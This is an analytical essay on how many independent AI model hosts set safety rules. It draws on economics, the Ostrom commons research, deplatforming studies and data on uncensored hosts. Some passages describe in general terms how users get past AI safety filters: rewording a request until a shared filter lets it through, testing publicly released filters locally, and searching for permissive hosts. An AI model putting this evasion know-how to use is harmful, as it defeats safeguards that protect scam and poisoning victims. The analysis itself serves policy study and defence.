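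Researchers are collecting better data on what people prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset of people's preferences between answers, with 66% of the comparisons in languages other than English. Models' ordinary answers were too alike to reveal how people's preferences differ, so the team generated contrasting ones. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests how well models fit particular groups. Few hosts will go to this much trouble, so a hospital's policy will probably reflect its managers and lawyers more than its patients.

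### Ostrom's case for many centres of decision

The best-developed argument for letting many bodies make their own rules comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied polycentric systems, which have many formally independent decision-making bodies. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small American police departments, she and her colleagues found no case in which a large central department outperformed small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and be in better repair than those run by the government.

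Ostrom gave three reasons why such arrangements can work well in cities. Small and medium-sized cities monitor performance better, dissatisfied residents can move away, and a small community can hire a larger supplier and replace it if the service is poor. All three have rough equivalents among hosts. Centralising some services can still help. Police work was more efficient where only a few providers ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. Hosts could likewise keep their own rules but share expensive work such as safety testing.

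She also looked for particular rules that succeeded everywhere and gave up, because the successful ones varied so much from place to place. What long-lasting systems had in common was a set of more general conditions. A later review covered more than 100 studies, and about two thirds of them confirmed that lasting systems mostly met the conditions and failed ones didn't. Model hosts meet some of them better than others:

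| Ostrom's condition | How far hosts meet it |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Hosts can limit access to their own service, but anyone can download the weights |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Many hosts can do this well |
| The people affected help make the rules | Customers can complain or leave, but a scam victim has no say in the scammer's host |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Some hosts keep logs, others keep nothing |
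| Penalties that start small and grow | A host can warn users and then ban them, but has little power over other hosts |

The third row describes the most serious problem. Farmers who take too much water hurt neighbours they know, and may go short themselves when the neighbours do the same. A host that helps someone write scam emails may never hear from the victims. So Ostrom's work supports local rules on matters that mainly affect a host's own users, such as how bluntly a hospital's assistant discusses drugs, but gives much less support to local rules where the harm falls on strangers.

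Her laboratory experiments support this. Groups sharing a resource came closest to the best possible result, reaching 90% of it, when members could talk to each other and chose their own system of fines. Large companies that host models could arrange something similar, but thousands of hobbyists who don't know about each other probably couldn't.

The claim that many hosts will learn by experiment also assumes that they face the same situation repeatedly and get reliable feedback, the conditions under which Ostrom expected people to learn. A host without logs gets almost no feedback. Hosts are also hard to compare when their users differ. If a school reports fewer incidents than a security firm, its filter may be better, or its pupils may ask less risky questions. To learn much from their different rules, hosts would have to publish their rules and results and sometimes test two rules on similar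 users.

### When every host makes the same mistake

Hosts that all rely on the same tool share its errors. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a tool can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the tool is better than what it replaces.

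In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own recruiter, it would get the recruiter's first choice whenever the two lists disagreed about who was best. Suppose for a moment that recruiter and algorithm are equally accurate. The second firm's average gain from having its own list is then

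E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

where π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the first and second candidates on its own list, and σ₁ is the value of the first candidate on the other firm's list. The last factor is 1 if the two lists have different people at the top and 0 if they agree. The gain is positive as long as a list's first choice is better on average than its second, even when the other list disagrees about the first.

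A slightly more accurate algorithm doesn't make up for this loss. Once the algorithm is accurate enough, each firm does better by using it, whatever its rival does. But a firm that switches also takes better candidates from its rival and has no reason to consider that harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, if firms also do better against less accurate rivals, there is always a level of accuracy at which both choose the algorithm and together hire worse people than their recruiters would have.

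This result supports local safety rules less than it may seem to. It depends on firms competing for people whom only one of them can hire, whereas many hosts can answer the same question. Even in hiring, the loss from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on that loss for one type of market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

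Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a separate harm that applies better to hosts, which is that a shared algorithm can shut the same person out everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it as

H = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ product of the decision-makers' individual failure rates

Independent errors would produce a value of 1, and a higher value means that the same people fail more often than chance would explain.

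Suppose 1,000 nurses each ask one harmless question about dangerous doses, and each of ten hosts has a filter that wrongly blocks 10% of such questions. If all ten use the same filter, the same 100 nurses get no answer anywhere. If the ten filters make independent errors, each host still blocks about 100 nurses, but the chance that all ten block a given nurse's question is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If one host blocks her question, she has a 90% chance of getting an answer from the next.

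Real filters would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 2% of the questions contain a phrase that every filter dislikes, and that the filters otherwise err independently:

| Filters at the ten hosts | Nurses blocked at each host | Nurses blocked at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One shared filter | 100 | 100 |
| Ten filters with one shared weakness | About 100 | About 20 |
| Ten filters with independent errors | About 100 | Almost certainly 0 |

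The 10% figure is hypothetical but plausible. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose models acting as moderators raised false alarms on 33% of harmless items on average, and four dedicated filters did better. People with harmful requests benefit in the same way, since they also need only one host to agree.

### How different are the hosts really?

Stranisci and colleagues' three filters give an idea of how closely real filters agree. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored 0.30, 0.34 and 0.60. If hosts used different filters, some users wrongly blocked by one could therefore get through another. But all three filters flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people, so a clinic for transgender patients couldn't count on avoiding the problem by changing suppliers.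 Two student annotators would have kept 91% of the filter-flagged sentences in their sample, though this isn't an ordinary error rate because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

The underlying models also resemble each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

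Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, where each firm had one job to fill, successful applicants got employers they liked better when all firms shared a model. That benefit is unlikely to carry over to hosts, because each host can serve many users.

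The training that developers use to turn raw models into assistants may be making models more alike. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models from ten developers make hiring decisions before and after that training. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Better judgement probably explains part of the rise, because the trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. Hosts concentrate on far fewer than ten model families, so they may be more alike than these models were.

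None of these hiring studies measured refusals, and hosts that share a model can still behave differently. Bommasani and colleagues expected shared base models to make failures more uniform, but their results were mixed. The results depended heavily on how people adapted the model, and retraining all of it produced more varied failures than training only a small final layer. Retraining can also change what a model refuses. Among the models Rager and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's retrained version of a Llama model refused political questions that Meta's original answered.

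Most hosts do much less than that. Rewriting the instructions may change little. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and making the instructions more or less detailed left 95% to 96% of a model's decisions unchanged. A policy with different rules might have had a larger effect.

Users can benefit from differences between hosts only if they can find a host that suits them. Ostrom's dissatisfied residents could see that their streets were unsafe before they moved. When a model refuses a question, the user usually can't tell whose rule blocked it or whether another host would answer. Perplexity's customers chose a model specifically for its rules, but for a while they didn't get those rules.

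## When does one permissive host undo the caution of the others?

If one host blocks a question about dangerous doses, a nurse or a poisoner can ask another host. Whether a single permissive host undoes the caution of the rest depends mainly on the kind of harm. Some harms can result from a single answer from one host. Others require a great many answers, or affect only the people who use a particular host.

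### Weakest links, sums and best shots

Economists have a way of sorting such cases. A public good is something that benefits a whole group, including members who did nothing to provide it, such as flood protection. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people and X is the amount that everyone gets, the three rules are:

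- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁ to xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁ to xₙ

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. The sea comes in at the weakest dike, so the strength of the others makes no difference.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to the security of computer systems. In his model, someone who gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort keeps adding effort until

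v × P′(x) = c

where P′(x) is the extra chance of success from a little more effort. This extra chance shrinks as effort grows, so people with low v or high c stop early. Under the sum rule, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member. As more people with different costs join, a sum-rule system becomes more reliable and a weakest-link system less so.

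Varian also shows that the weakest-link rule does no damage when all members are identical, because they all choose the level of effort that is best for the group. Problems arise when members differ, and hosts differ a lot. A host whose misused answers hurt only strangers has a v close to zero, and in this model it makes no effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. This result is only partly reassuring, because a permissive host may not share in the loss.

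### Which harms follow which rule?

The weakest-link rule applies when a single answer is enough to cause harm. If someone needs one set of instructions for making a poison, refusals from 999 hosts don't stop them once the thousandth host answers. They can also copy the answer and pass it on, so it doesn't help if that host becomes stricter the next day.

Someone planning a poisoning can run a small model on a gaming PC at home without anyone's permission, so they may not need a permissive host to get around the cautious ones. A permissive host makes the most difference for models too large for ordinary hardware, or for people who couldn't set up a model themselves.

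High-volume abuse such as fraud is closer to the sum rule. Suppose a gaming PC writes one personalised scam message every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. A gang that wants a million messages a day needs about 116 such machines, so every host that turns it away makes its work a little harder. But one large commercial host could produce all the messages. So for fraud, permissive hosts' share of total computing capacity matters more than their number.

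Harm to a host's own users follows none of the three rules, because each host's caution protects only its own users. If a host removes the instructions that make a model direct suicidal users to a helpline, its users are in more danger, but other hosts' users are as safe as before. The main exception is a user who leaves a careful host because of its caution.

Some safety work follows the best-shot rule. If one organisation builds a very good test for dangerous answers and publishes it, every host can use it, and a second, worse test adds little. Harrison and Hirshleifer found that free riding was greatest under this rule, so hosts may all wait for someone else to pay for the test.

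### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every host means well, one of them may make a harmful mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each member judges independently whether the action would do good, and acts if it seems so. If the action is harmful, a single member who is too optimistic will still take it. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, expecting "little harm", and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

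In their model, each agent's estimate is the action's true value V* plus a random error. If V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly sees it as positive is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

where F gives the probability that the error is below a certain size. The chance that at least one of n agents makes this mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an action's true value is −1 and each agent's estimate of it has an independent, bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. With only four agents, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%.

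Hosts might do much better than that on a clearly harmful request. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of allowing it, which in the same model corresponds to a request whose true value is about 2.6 standard deviations below zero. With ten hosts, the chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. That chance passes 50% at 139 hosts and is more than 99% with 1,000.

The formula assumes that hosts err independently and are equally careful. Real hosts run models from the same few families and make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one allows the request. But some hosts are permissive on purpose. For such a host, p may be close to 1, and then that host alone is enough to make it likely that the request is allowed somewhere.

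Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents who could act alone become less willing to do so. They can share their evidence and reasoning first, and consider that an agent who is alone in favour is probably the most optimistic. In one worked example, an agent should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, and 1 when there are four. More simply, agents can defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote. For hosts, this could mean a common list of requests that they all refuse, with exceptions only by wide agreement. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss whether people who can't take the action but would suffer from it should get a vote, as the victims of a scam might want.

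Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle, that history might have gone worse if everyone had conformed. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg did so anyway. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection its main case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, and if so, the curse would have partly corrected that bias.

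The objection partly applies to hosts too. Perplexity acted alone when it retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer political questions, and a rule of deferring to other hosts could have stopped it. Such a rule seems easiest to defend for a short list of requests that nearly everyone considers seriously harmful, and hardest to defend where many hosts refuse too much.

### What a shared filter changes

Hosts could respond to the curse by each becoming stricter, or by adopting the same filter. These have very different effects on the chance that at least one host allows a given harmful request:

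| Arrangement | 10 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, each host allows 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Independent errors, each host allows 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| One shared filter, which allows 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Making every host ten times as strict only offsets a tenfold increase in the number of hosts, whereas the number of hosts doesn't matter if they all share a filter.

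However, hosts that share a filter also share its mistakes. In both the first and last rows, an average of five of the 1,000 hosts allow each harmful request. When errors are independent, a few hosts will answer almost every such request. With the shared filter, all 1,000 hosts refuse 199 out of 200 requests and answer the other one.

A determined user will reword the request to look for a version that passes. If each new wording has an independent 0.5% chance of passing, someone who tries 200 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and it will work on every host. In effect, n in the formula now counts attempts instead of hosts. This is an improvement if hosts can limit attempts, for example by closing an account after a run of blocked requests. It doesn't help much if users can test the filter on their own computers, as they can when its developer has released it publicly.

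A host can reduce the damage by running its own filter as well as the shared one. If each host's own filter independently stops 90% of what the shared filter misses, a request that passes the shared filter will succeed at about 100 of 1,000 hosts instead of all of them. That helps a lot against fraud, which depends on capacity, but very little against someone who needs a single dangerous answer, because at least one host will almost certainly provide it.

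A few hosts that stay outside the arrangement can also undo most of its benefit. If 990 hosts share the filter and ten careful ones keep their own filters, the chance that at least one host allows the request rises from 0.5% to about 5.4%. If the ten are permissive and each allows half of such requests, the chance rises to 99.9%. A common floor, a minimum set of rules that all participating hosts apply, deals fairly well with honest mistakes by its members. It works against deliberately permissive outsiders only if users have trouble finding them.

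### How hard is it to find a permissive host?

A user with a public directory of permissive hosts can find one on the first try. Without a directory, if 5% of hosts were permissive and users tried hosts at random, finding a permissive one would take 20 tries on average (1 ÷ 0.05). About half of users would succeed by the 14th try, and about one in ten would still be looking after 45.

Having to search for a permissive host matters most for people who give up easily. Someone who stops after three refusals has a 14% chance of finding one. A teenager acting on impulse might well stop there, but a patient criminal would keep trying and could write a program to send the requests.

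Friction also prevents more harm when each try increases the user's risk of being caught. If hosts ask for a payment card or proof of identity, someone who tries 20 hosts leaves a record with each, and any of them might report the user. Friction works better against fraud than against a single dangerous answer, because a scammer has to find another host whenever an account is closed, while a poisoner needs only one answer. Some crimes also depend on timing, so a delay of a few days may be enough to prevent them.

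A directory removes most of these obstacles, and only one person has to search for everyone to benefit. But a list of hobbyists' machines wouldn't stay useful for long, because most of the exposed machines that Xu and colleagues tracked soon vanished from their addresses. Some entries would also be decoys like the ones Lenhard described. A stable company that advertises its lack of restrictions, perhaps to win customers, is much easier to find, even without a directory.

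### Where banned communities went

The evidence on displacement, the movement of refused users to somewhere that accepts them, is better for social media than for AI. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump and the other was for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The study compares activity in the 120 days before and after each move, allowing for existing trends.

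Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community. Both communities also had fewer active users and fewer newcomers. Posts per member rose, but mainly because the most dedicated members were the ones who moved. Members whose usernames the researchers could match across the two sites typically posted about 40% less than before in the Trump community and 30% less in the incel community. The share of toxic posts rose by about 32% among matched members of the Trump community but did not change significantly among the incels.

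This suggests that a ban can reduce harmful activity even when a permissive alternative exists. The study covers only two communities and one destination for each, though, so it misses anyone who went elsewhere. Leaders also organised both moves, which probably made them more successful than most.

The case of Kiwi Farms, an online harassment forum, is closer to that of model hosts because the forum depended on companies willing to serve it. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes what happened after a campaign against the forum began in August 2022. Cloudflare, which had protected the site from floods of junk traffic, dropped it on 3 September. A Russian competitor did the same two days later, and another firm followed on 15 September. Several of the world's largest network operators later blocked routes to the site. It went completely offline for about a week in September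 and again in October, but came back after its administrator found other providers.

Enough companies were still willing to serve the forum to keep it running, as the weakest-link rule would suggest. But the disruption cut its activity by about half. Around 87% of its casual users left, compared with half of its core members. The added difficulty mainly deterred the least committed users, who may not have been doing the most harm.

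Other studies have found mixed results. According to *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), people banned from Twitter were more active on the permissive site Gettr, and stayed longer, than similar users who still had Twitter accounts. But *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans reduced the attention influencers received across the internet. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) estimated that banning one incel community sent 46 additional users to a Reddit group that helps people leave such movements. That nearly doubled the expected number, but 46 is still very few people.

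Newcomers can also change the platform they join. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied Voat, a permissive copy of Reddit, after four waves of Reddit bans. Toxicity doubled in the six communities they examined, which covered ordinary subjects such as games and technology. Few newcomers became central members, so the change came mostly from their numbers. The researchers counted everyone who joined after a ban as a newcomer, including people who had never belonged to a banned group.

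Harmful use moves more easily between model hosts than between social networks. A banned community loses its audience and its supply of recruits when it moves, and its members may not all follow. Someone who wants an answer from a model needs no audience and can get the same model elsewhere. The falls of 50% or more in these studies therefore probably overstate how much harmful use would disappear if most hosts refused it. The difference between casual and committed users seems more likely to carry over to model hosts, but Voat's problem seems less likely to, because users of a model host don't normally meet each other.

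### What is known about attackers

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The attackers use frameworks, software that lets a model carry out many steps of an attack by itself. These were originally designed for people to test their own organisations' defences. The NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to the wide availability of frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

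The statement is good evidence that attackers use open models, and it suggests that they gain speed, persistence and lower costs. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. These attacks are therefore more like fraud than like a single dangerous answer, so each host that closed an attacker's account might help a little. The agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so potential victims can do a lot without hosts' help.

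The NCSC's phrase is much weaker evidence about hosts' rules. An attacker who uses an "open model" might run it on their own hardware, install it on a rented machine or send requests to someone else's service. In the first two cases the attacker is the host, so stricter rules elsewhere would change nothing. The phrase doesn't distinguish between these cases, or between open models and illegally resold access. It also doesn't show whether attackers had tried stricter hosts first, and we would need to know that to call this displacement.

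The size of the increase is unclear too. Three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often without exploiting many new ones.

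Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models have caught up enough that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. If so, hosts' rules could still make attacks harder, but they couldn't keep these abilities from attackers. Closed models don't solve the problem either. In its *attack navigator*, Anthropic described attackers misusing its own models and found that the danger of their actions depended on the techniques they asked for, not on how they reached the model.

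A more direct test would be whether attacks that relied on a large permissive host stop when it closes. If they do, its rules mattered, but less so if the attacks continue through another host or on the attackers' own machines. Vu and colleagues could do something similar for Kiwi Farms because its posts were public. Requests to a model are private, so researchers would need hosts' logs, and many permissive hosts probably don't keep any.

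## Does competition push hosts to loosen their rules?

The calculations so far have treated each host's rules as fixed. But hosts compete for customers, and one that loses business to a permissive rival may start to refuse fewer requests. If others follow, the result is a race to the bottom, in which every host ends up with looser rules than it wanted. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about when such races happen, mostly with companies and governments in mind.

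### Cary against Winter on company law

A company can register in any US state, wherever it has its headquarters, and that state's law then governs its internal affairs. States earn money from registrations, and Delaware has attracted by far the most. In the 1970s William Cary, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) summarises this view by noting that managers "ultimately decide where to incorporate". Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, replied that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers who needed capital would look for laws that protected investors, and states would compete to offer them.

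Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, argues that whether corporate law gets better or worse depends less on competition between states than on who has power inside the company. Founders who are about to sell shares to the public will get a lower price if they incorporate in a state with bad law, so they have reason to choose well. Once the shares are sold, managers may own few of them and can often block a move to another state that would reduce their power. Kahan thinks the evidence is almost certain to be inconclusive, because moderate versions of the "race to the top" and "race to the bottom" theories predict nearly the same thing.

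A school choosing a model host is like those founders, because it will get the complaints if the host is too lax. A scammer who chooses a lax host loses nothing. The scammer's victims have no say in the choice and are worse off than Cary's shareholders, who can at least vote and sell their shares. Winter's argument may therefore hold for harm to a host's own customers, but not for harm to strangers.

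### When trade raises standards

The political scientist David Vogel found that trade sometimes makes rules stricter. Vogel and Kagan call this the California effect (*Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, 2002). A carmaker that wants to sell in California has to meet the state's strict limits on exhaust fumes. Once it has paid to redesign its cars, it would like to sell the same design everywhere and have its rivals bear the same cost, so it may lobby for strict rules at home.

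Trade is most likely to push an exporter towards stricter rules when the rule concerns the product, the strict market is large, compliance costs little compared with the value of access to that market, and the exporter's main customers live under much stricter rules than its own. The first condition matters because buyers can't tell steel made in a dirty furnace from steel made in a clean one. In the European Union, rules on products such as cars tended to rise towards those of the greener countries, while rules on factories often settled at the level of the least strict countries.

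A host's filter is part of the product, since a school can see which answers reach its pupils. Logging and abuse teams are part of the host's operations, which customers mostly don't see. The California effect, in which companies adopt a large market's strict rules everywhere, may also be weaker for hosts because they can easily offer two versions. A host can switch off a filter for one customer and leave it on for another, while a carmaker has to redesign a car to make a dirtier one.

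The "California effect" isn't universal, even for goods. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California had at best a minor influence on other states' spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994. Greenhill reports that a country's labour rights are influenced by whom it trades with, rather than how much it trades. If the same is true of hosts, one that sells mainly to hospitals will face more pressure to be strict than a much bigger one that sells to hobbyists.

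### When buyers can't see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail even though buyers want good quality and would pay for it. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so ideally every car would change hands. But buyers can't see quality, so all cars sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. At any price p up to 2, the average car on sale is worth

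(3/2) × (p/2) = 3p/4

to a buyer, which is always less than p. No trade takes place at all.

A host that pays for good filters and an abuse team has the same problem as the seller of a good used car. If customers can't tell it from a careless host, they won't pay more for its service, and it will be tempted to cut back on safety. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licences, which help buyers recognise quality or protect them if they choose badly.

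Permissiveness is much easier to check than strictness. Someone who wants a model that rarely refuses can send a few requests that other hosts decline and read the replies. Checking that a host is strict takes many harmful requests on many subjects, and the tests have to be repeated whenever the host changes something. So lax hosts can advertise what they sell more convincingly than strict ones can. Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's used-car market, who know what they are selling, a host that has never tested its compressed copy may know as little about it as its customers do.

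### How well do hosts fit these theories?

Most of the research that Vogel and Kagan review found little sign of governments racing to the bottom. Obeying environmental rules costs most firms a modest amount, and moving a factory is expensive. Spar and Yoffie, whose work they summarise, expect a race only when products or their main inputs are much the same everywhere, rules differ a lot, and firms lose little by relocating. Factories rarely meet all three conditions, but hosts come close. Hosts of the same model start from the same weights, and a customer who uses a router can switch hosts by changing a setting.

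There is also newer evidence for the race theory. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of American states' enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. They found that states responded to each other asymmetrically, as the theory predicts. Roughly, this means states follow laxer rivals down more readily than stricter ones up. The study measured enforcement, which can weaken even if the law doesn't change.

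| Theory | Direction | What it needs | Where hosts fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cary | Looser | Those who choose gain from laxity and others pay | Fraud and other harm to strangers |
| Spar and Yoffie | Looser | Similar products, different rules, cheap moves | Customers who use routers |
| Akerlof | Worse quality | Buyers want quality but can't recognise it | Customers who want a strict host but can't test one |
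| Winter | Stricter | Those who pay for bad rules can see them and react | Schools, hospitals and banks that test hosts |
| Vogel | Stricter | Rules affect the product, and the strict market is large | Filters, but not logs or abuse teams |

### A game between two hosts

Engel points out that legal scholars usually base the race argument on game theory, especially the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two hosts offer the same model and each chooses strict or lax rules. The figures below are invented, and each cell gives host A's earnings, then host B's.

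| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A is lax | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B is strict, A earns 10 by being strict and 13 by being lax. If B is lax, A earns 6 by being strict and 8 by being lax. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed strict.

Now suppose some customers will pay for strictness if they can verify it, and that this adds 4 to what any strict host earns. Two strict hosts then earn 14 each, and a strict host with a lax rival earns 10. A now prefers to be strict whatever its rival does, because it earns 14 instead of 13 if the rival is strict, and 10 instead of 8 if the rival is lax.

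A penalty can have the same effect. A host gains 3 by being lax if its rival is strict and 2 if its rival is lax, so an expected penalty above 3 makes strictness the better choice in both cases. The expected penalty is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If a lax host has a 10% chance of losing 40 because of a lawsuit or a payment provider's withdrawal, the expected penalty is 4, which is enough. If the loss were 10, its probability would have to be above 30%.

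When the premium is between 2 and 3, one host stays strict and the other stays lax. At a premium of 2.5, for example, the strict host earns 8.5 and would earn 8 if it loosened its rules. The lax host earns 13 and would earn 12.5 if it became strict. Neither gains by switching, so the strict host serves cautious customers and the lax host serves everyone else. The premium needed for this specialisation is only slightly smaller than the one needed for both hosts to be strict.

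The hosts might also restrain each other if they expect to compete for a long time. Suppose each stays strict as long as the other does, but becomes lax for good if the other loosens. Loosening then earns 13 once and 8 in every later period, instead of 10 each time. Staying strict is at least as good for a host that values earnings in the next period at 60% or more of the same earnings now. This only works if each host can see what the other is doing, and it doesn't stop a third, lax host from opening.

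### How much does laxity earn?

In the game, a lone lax host earns 13 because many customers prefer it, but that might not be true of real hosts. A company that uses a model to sort invoices will rarely have a request refused, so it has little reason to care how often a host refuses. Lax rules attract people whose requests other hosts refuse, rightly or wrongly.

The American company Venice, which began in 2024, shows that enough people want a private, unrestricted chatbot to support a business. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) describes it as selling a private and unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT, with more than 200 open and closed models. It raised its first outside capital, $65 million, in July 2026, after becoming profitable in the first quarter, according to The Defiant's *Venice Raises $65M Series A at $1B Valuation Led by Dragonfly*.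 Since Venice sells both privacy and permissiveness, its success doesn't show how much customers value either alone.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that Venice paid an outside developer to make a version of an open-weight model that rarely refuses. Venice sells access to it for $0.20 per million tokens of input, and a version for role play costs $0.50. When OpenRouter added the basic model in July 2025, it advertised a refusal rate of 2.2%, against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. OpenRouter (2025) also promised no filtering on the server. The test prompts must have been chosen to provoke refusals, because both Claude and GPT-4o-mini refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests. Still, a mainstream router evidently thought that a low refusal rate would attract customers.

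Another host, Phala, listed the same model in January 2026 at the price given in OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025). The matching prices don't show whether customers pay extra for the lack of refusals. Finding out would require comparing the price with what the same host charges for the original model. Phala also offers attestation, which could help a permissive host prove that it hasn't quietly changed the model, just as it could help a strict host prove that it is strict.

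Little is known about the customers. 10a Labs found 77 public software projects that used Venice's service or the model Venice had commissioned. They included chatbots, coding assistants and security tools, and at least one was a copy of a chatbot known for criminal use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects in all that used models that don't refuse requests, from Venice or elsewhere, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. An AI model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. The data exclude private projects, which probably include most paying businesses.

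Some users object to refusals on principle. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a programmer who makes software for removing refusals complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Other users may be tired of being refused wrongly, like the nurse who asked about dangerous doses. A strict host can win those customers back by making its filter more accurate, without allowing anything harmful.

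Strict rules also cost money to enforce. A filter that has a tenth as many parameters as the model and reads every request and answer adds very roughly a tenth to the computing bill. Suppose a host takes in $100,000 a month and spends $50,000 on computing. The filter would cost it about $5,000 a month. If wrong refusals drove away a tenth of its customers, the host would lose about the same amount, because it would lose $10,000 in revenue and save $5,000 on computing. These figures are made up, but they suggest that a host with an inaccurate filter may gain more from improving it than from switching it off.

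### How much does strictness earn?

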